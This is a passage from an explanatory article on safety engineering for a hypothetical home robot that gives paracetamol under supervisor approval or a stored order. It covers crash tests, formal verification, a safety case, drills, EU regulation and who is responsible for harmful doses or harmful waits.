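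| Given too early | Rob leaves five hours between doses instead of six | It uses local time, and the clocks went forward in the night |
| Given too late | The patient gets the tablets at noon instead of 7:15 | Each new call restarts the 15-minute count |
| Given twice | Rob gives two tablets, restarts, and gives two more | It crashed before recording the first dose |

The supervisor's command, "approve", needs its own table. She can approve an unsafe dose, approve a dose too late or not respond at all. Rob's requirements have to allow for all three.

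### From an unsafe act to a test

Suppose Rob hands over two tablets at 7:20, but its software crashes before recording them. After the restart, the patient is still in pain, the supervisor still hasn't answered, and the log shows no dose since midnight. If the patient is too distressed or forgetful to mention the tablets, Rob may give another 1,000 mg.

The stored order requires Rob to compare the log with the number of tablets left. This should catch the mistake, but only if Rob physically counts the tablets. If the software instead calculates the number by subtracting the logged doses from the last refill, it is comparing the log with itself.

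A requirement to prevent this could read: "Rob shall save a 'dose started' entry before it unlocks the store. If it finds an unfinished entry after a restart, it shall treat the dose as taken until a physical count shows otherwise."

To test this, the developer stops the software at four points: before the entry, between the entry and the unlocking, after the unlocking, and after the handover. Each run then continues, and the patient asks for tablets again. Rob fails if it ever releases more than two tablets in six hours.

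A robot that gives nothing after a crash would pass that test. But if the software stopped before the store opened, the patient has had no tablets and still needs them. The test should therefore also require that, in those runs, Rob counts the tablets, finds none missing and gives the dose within, say, five minutes. A requirement written to stop one unsafe act can easily cause another, so the developer should check each new requirement against the whole table.

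### What the MammoBot study changed about human timing

MammoBot is a pair of robot arms that supports women with reduced upper-body strength during a breast X-ray. Staff can't hold the patient because of the radiation. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) analysed the prototype with STPA and Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design (SHARD).

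In SHARD, analysts go through a process step by step and consider what would happen if each step deviated in one of five ways: omission, commission (acting without a valid reason), early, late and value (wrong information or force). The team used it to find technical and procedural faults in eight stages of the X-ray session. They then used STPA to examine unsafe acts by people, analysing the radiographer and the patient separately. For example, a radiographer might accept the patient's posture before it is stable, and a patient might move before the arms have returned to rest.

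Many of the hazards arose when the system's parts worked as intended but people acted at the wrong moment or misread what it was doing. The team responded mostly by changing the machine rather than by recommending more training. They tightened all 19 original requirements and added eight.

| | Before the analysis | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Radiographer's command | The robot responds within one second | It responds only when the system, the posture and the patient are ready; the one-second limit applies from then |
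| X-ray | The robot holds the posture and reports deviations | The X-ray stays locked until the patient and the arms are still, the patient assents and the radiographer confirms |
| Change of posture | The robot detects it and helps with repositioning | Work pauses for a minimum settling period and a new check |
| Interruption | The session can stop at once | The robot also rechecks posture, planned movement and readiness before it resumes |

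The first set of requirements relied heavily on the radiographer pressing the button at the right moment, but under the second set, pressing it too early has no effect.

The new check after an interruption would be useful for Rob, because an approval can arrive hours after the request. Another new requirement, that MammoBot get confirmation in several steps or from several sources before starting a safety-critical act, would suit Rob badly. If Rob needed approval from two nurses who each independently answered 80% of calls, it would get both approvals only 64% of the time.

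MammoBot can use strict locks because a radiographer is nearby and its arms can relax into a low-force position. A locked medicine store leaves Rob's patient in pain, so each of Rob's locks needs a time limit and an instruction for what to do when it expires. Stefanakos and colleagues also recommend time limits, to avoid silent failures and prolonged discomfort.

The study's results come from a model of the session and from expert judgement, since no clinic uses the robot yet. The study rates the hazards in words, from "annoyance" to "high", and treats the new requirements as a starting point for testing. It is good evidence that the two methods find problems early, but it doesn't show how many problems remain.

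### Why a robot that people ignore is unsafe

Many assistive robots protect people only by giving them information. The Care-O-bot, a mobile robot with an arm and a tray, can remind someone to take a tablet, but the person has to take it. In *Considering human/machine interactions*, guidance published by the University of York, Menon argues that such a robot can't protect people if they stop paying attention to it.

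Menon uses "social credibility" to mean how well a robot keeps to the social norms of the home. A robot loses credibility if it interrupts too often, comes too close or ignores how the person reacts. If its credibility falls below a certain level, the person starts to ignore the robot or switches it off. The guidance cites a study of drivers who wanted to be able to turn off an irritating speed warning even though they agreed it would be helpful.

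Menon recommends that a robot with low credibility drop or delay alerts that don't matter for safety, approach more slowly or speak more quietly. Rob could stop offering drinks and television so that the patient still listens when Rob asks about a missed dose. But speaking quietly is a poor choice if the patient is hard of hearing, and offering a drink may matter for safety if the patient is prone to dehydration. A clinician should decide which alerts Rob may drop for each patient.

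The supervisor can lose patience with Rob too. If it calls her about trivial things all day, she is more likely to ignore its calls at night.

An afternoon of laboratory testing won't reveal much of this, because irritation builds up over weeks. The developer needs a long trial that records how often people ignore, silence or switch off the robot. These figures also help in interpreting the others, because a robot that is switched off makes no calls and so records no unanswered ones.

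### What formal verification can prove

Testing covers some of the situations a robot might meet, while formal verification uses mathematics to cover all the situations in a model. In model checking, which is one form of formal verification, a program searches every possible sequence of events in the model for one that breaks a stated rule.

Webster, Dixon and colleagues (2015), in *Toward Reliable Autonomous Robotic Assistants Through Formal Verification*, applied this to a Care-O-bot in a sensor-equipped house at the University of Hertfordshire. They translated the robot's 31 default rules into a model and checked four properties, one of which concerned a medicine due at 5 p.m.:

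□(*time = 5 p.m.* → ◇B *medicine due*)

In this logic, □ means "at every moment", ◇ means "now or at some later time", and B means that the robot believes what follows. The paper also uses a belief for the clock, which the formula above leaves out. The property says that whenever it is 5 p.m., the robot will believe, then or later, that the medicine is due.

In the first model, the person chose among six options each hour, such as watching television or sending the robot to the kitchen. The program searched 302,160 states in about ten seconds and found no violation. The team then made the simulated person more realistic, using a log of one person who lived in the house for four days and 11 hours. The largest model had 133 combinations of activities and about 4.4 million states. Checking it took 14 minutes and again found no violation.

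The proof is valid, but it covers less than a family might assume. It covers the robot's belief that the medicine is due, but not whether the patient hears the reminder or swallows the tablet. It also sets no deadline for forming that belief. The first model ran from noon to 9 p.m., so a robot that formed the belief at 8:59 p.m. would satisfy the formula.

The proof also assumes that the sensors are always right. Ramanayake and Nallur make a similar assumption about their simulated reminder robot, which can tell "with good accuracy" whether the resident has taken the medicine. In a real home, a patient could mislead the sensors by hiding a tablet in a cheek.

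Assumptions about people and events matter just as much. In *The fridge door is open*, Dixon, Webster and colleagues built another model of the same robot. Their first study had assumed that the doorbell never rang and left out the priorities that decide which task the robot does first. In the new model, the doorbell, the fridge and the television could change at any moment, and urgent tasks could interrupt others. The team could no longer prove any of the properties from the first study.

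Under the robot's priority rules, a visitor or an open fridge could delay the 5 p.m. medicine reminder or cut it short. Checking the doorbell had a priority of 80 and warning about an open fridge had 60, while the reminder had only 50 and could be interrupted. Dixon and colleagues did not test the reminder itself. A designer who noticed the problem could correct the number in a minute. Model checkers help designers notice such problems because they can display the sequence of events that breaks a rule.

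A robot can also correctly follow a bad rule. *A refinement checking based strategy for component-based systems evolution* (2020) uses a simple health-care robot to illustrate a method for changing software. If the robot's camera detects facial numbness or fainting, it injects the patient with a painkiller, then phones a neighbour, 911 and the family. It waits for an acknowledgement before it resumes monitoring.

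A model checker could confirm that the software does exactly this, but it has no medical knowledge, so it could not flag a numb face as a possible sign of a stroke. It could also show that the robot never checks on the patient again if nobody acknowledges the calls, but only if someone had set it to check for that.

Rob's developer should ask for at least two proofs. The first should show that the store never opens without permission or a valid stored order. A robot that never gave out medication would also meet that requirement, so the second should show that if the patient asks for tablets that the order allows and nobody decides within 15 minutes, Rob offers them within the next minute. The model used in the proofs should include network failure, a supervisor who doesn't respond and a crash at any moment. The proofs would still assume that Rob heard the patient correctly and that the log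 is complete, so the developer has to test those assumptions separately.

### A safety case for Rob

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It starts with a top claim, which in Rob's case could be:

> Rob is acceptably safe for giving ordinary paracetamol, with permission or under a stored order, to patients who meet the order's conditions, in homes with two independent connections. This includes times when nobody answers.

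The claim is deliberately narrow and doesn't cover morphine or homes with a single connection. "Acceptably" also needs a definition that can be checked, such as a maximum rate of wrong doses and a maximum wait. Clinicians and patients should agree on the definition before the developer sees any results.

| Sub-claim | Main evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Rob gives a dose only with permission or within the order | Formal verification; crash tests | A way to open the store that bypasses the software |
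| Rob knows enough to apply the order | Tests of its hearing, log and tablet count with older people, some of them in pain | Relatives who give tablets without recording them |
| Rob keeps to its time limits when nobody answers | Drills with the network cut and the supervisor silent | A kind of failure that no drill covered |
| Patients wait no longer for relief than they did before Rob came | Waiting times before and after | Fewer visits from carers |
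| People go on using Rob and answering its calls | Records of ignored prompts, missed calls and switch-offs | Too many trivial alerts |

Developers are more likely to leave out the fourth sub-claim than any other, because it depends on the care company as much as on the robot. If carers visited less often, as they did in the Finnish trial of medicine dispensers, a patient could wait longer for help than before even though every part of the robot worked.

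The safety case also needs updating when the robot's rules change. The software that De Sanctis and colleagues designed lets people add or remove rules after the robot has gone into service. This is useful when a rule turns out to be wrong, but a new rule can conflict with an old one, so the company should repeat the proofs and the relevant drills before patients depend on the new rule.

### Drills with nobody answering

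The first drills should take place in a test home, with an actor as the patient and dummy tablets. Later drills can take place in real homes if the patient agrees and a nurse waits in the next room. Nobody should withhold a painkiller from a patient in pain to see what the robot does.

| Drill | Rob passes if it |
|---|---|
| Unplug the router before the patient asks | Switches to the mobile network and calls the supervisor |
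| Cut both connections | Applies the stored order on time, sounds its alarm and brings the patient's phone |
| Deliver every message, but have the supervisor stay silent | Calls the second clinician after five minutes |
| Have an operator answer who can't approve medicines | Records that somebody knows, and keeps looking for a decision |
| Have the supervisor refuse and then stop answering | Withholds the tablets, explains why and offers other relief |
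| Take two tablets from the store without telling Rob | Notices that the count and the log disagree, and doesn't assume that the log is right |

The supervisor should know that drills happen but not when, because a nurse who expects a call at 4am will answer it. Another nurse should cover her real patients during each drill.

The number of drills needed depends on the error rate the developer wants to rule out. If the true chance of a wrong dose in each drill is *p*, *n* independent drills will all go well with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the chance is below *p*, the developer needs enough faultless drills to bring that probability down to 5%.

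The developer would need 29 faultless drills to show that paracetamol meets the earlier illustrative limit, a chance of error below 1 in 10. A tenfold margin would lower that limit to 1 in 100, which takes 299 faultless drills. The limit for the opioid was 1 in 500 before any margin, which takes 1,497.

A company could run 299 drills in a few months. It could also run 1,497, but repeating one easy drill that many times would prove very little. The drills would have to resemble real mornings, and an actor with a script is unlikely to be as confused as some patients, or to find as many ways of hiding tablets.

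### Measures from real homes

After the robot goes into service, the company should track at least these figures:

- the share of requests that nobody answers, for each hour of the day
- the time until somebody acknowledges a request, and until somebody decides
- the time from the patient's request to relief
- the doses Rob gives under stored orders, and how many a clinician later judges wrong
- how often people ignore Rob or switch it off

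An average can hide very long waits. If 99 patients get relief in 20 minutes and one waits ten hours, the average is 25.8 minutes, which looks quite good. The company should report the longest waits separately and investigate each one. It should also count patients who never reported relief, perhaps because they gave up asking, since leaving them out would improve the figures by dropping the worst cases.

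To measure relief, Rob has to keep asking about the pain or watching the patient, and not everyone will welcome that. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (Zhong and Schmiedel, 2025) describes an earlier study of a robot that films an older person in the bathroom to detect falls. Medical staff were concerned about dignity and about respecting a request to stop, while caregivers saw the observation as part of their duty. Asking aloud about pain after 30 and 60 minutes is much less intrusive than using a camera, though it won't work for patients who can't answer.

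The company should also decide in advance which results would make it withdraw Rob's authority to give tablets. If it does, carers must resume visits the same day, or the patient loses access to the medicine.

### Standards and laws

No single standard covers a robot that moves around a home and gives medicine. The obvious candidate is ISO 13482, a standard for personal care robots, including mobile servant robots. Standards from ISO, the international standards body, are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

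ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014) is still the published edition. In June 2026, its replacement, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was a final draft awaiting approval. The new edition is not intended for medical applications, so it could help with Rob's wheels and arm but not with the decision to give a tablet.

| Standard or law | What it would cover for Rob | Status in early December 2026 |
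|---|---|---|
| ISO 13482 | Moving around the home and touching people | 2014 edition published; replacement at final-draft stage in June |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Selecting and giving medicine | In application since May 2021; the European Commission proposed amendments in December 2025 |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Mechanical and control hazards | Replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027 |
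| New EU Product Liability Directive | Compensation for harm from a defective robot | Covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |

Under the Medical Device Regulation, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as treating or alleviating disease. If Rob qualified, the maker would need clinical evidence and would have to keep monitoring the robot after sale. Calling Rob a "companion" in the brochure wouldn't remove these duties if the instructions explained how to load the painkillers. The AI Act's duty of human oversight would also apply.

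A medical device that is also a machine must also meet the machinery requirements where these are more specific. Genorma's standards catalogue entry, *prEN ISO 13482*, lists both the old Machinery Directive and the new regulation as legislation related to the European version of the draft standard.

Under the new Product Liability Directive, an injured person doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless, only that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. The directive explicitly treats software as a product, and a maker can also be liable for a defect that arrives in a later update under its control. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and may presume a defect if it doesn't, so a maker has a strong reason to keep Rob's log intact. EU countries have until 9 December to put the directive into national law. Robots already on the market by then stay under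 the old rules.

### Who is responsible for a harmful dose or a harmful wait

Responsibility depends on who could have prevented the harm and whose job it was to do so. Rob can't be held responsible, and in many cases the patient can't either. Thomessen notes in *How to manage the safety of service robots* that nursing-home residents with dementia are formally not responsible for safety conflicts with robots, and concludes that these robots need extra measures to reduce risk.

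| | Responsible for a harmful dose if | Responsible for a harmful wait if |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | Rob breaks the order or misreads its own log | Rob doesn't notice that a call has failed, or has no instructions for silence |
| Care provider | It doesn't tell Rob about a new medicine or the patient's weight loss | It has nobody on call at night, or never reviews unanswered requests |
| Supervisor | She approves a dose without reading the request | She is on duty and ignores the call, or promises to ring back and doesn't |
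| Prescriber | The order sets a dose that is wrong for this patient | The patient plainly needed an order, and the prescriber didn't write one or let it lapse |

Often more than one party is responsible. Suppose a patient's weight falls from 60 kg to 45 kg over a winter, and the robot, Rob, goes on giving 1,000 mg doses until the patient's liver fails. The order excluded anyone below 50 kg and expired after 28 days. Much of the blame is the prescriber's if they renewed the order each month without asking for a new weight, but the care company's if the prescriber asked and the company copied out the old figure. The robot's maker might share the blame if the software accepted the same weight five months running without querying it.

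Suppose the supervisor's phone is off and the patient waits ten hours in agony. If the supervisor was on duty, she should have kept her phone on. If her shift had ended and nobody had taken over, the company that drew up the rota is at fault. A maker that sold Rob with one connection and no stored order may share the blame, because failed calls are foreseeable. A telephone company could also share it if it disconnected the line knowing that a care robot used it.

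Legal claims over waits are likely to be harder to win than claims over overdoses, because ten hours of pain may leave no physical trace, whereas an overdose leaves tablets missing and may show up in a blood test. Product liability law compensates for death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, but pain that passes without injury may not qualify. A patient could also argue that Rob was defective because it failed to relieve pain. Under the new directive, a court judging a defect considers whether a product meant to prevent damage failed to do so, but it would have to decide whether Rob is that kind of product.

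This difference gives makers a reason to build robots that refuse too often. If an overdose can cost a company millions and a night of untreated pain costs it nothing, its lawyers will prefer a robot that waits for permission. Contracts could partly correct this. A local authority that buys Rob could set a maximum time for relieving pain and charge the provider for each breach, as it might for a missed visit. It would have to exclude cases in which a clinician refused the dose for good reason, or the penalty would push supervisors to approve every request.

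A contract should also state who is responsible at each hour of the day. One of MammoBot's new requirements is that people can see at every stage whether the system or the radiographer is responsible for moving to the next one. For Rob, the equivalent is a rota stored on the robot, with a named person for every hour and a recorded handover between shifts. The company can then find any gap in the rota, such as one at 4am, before it affects a patient.
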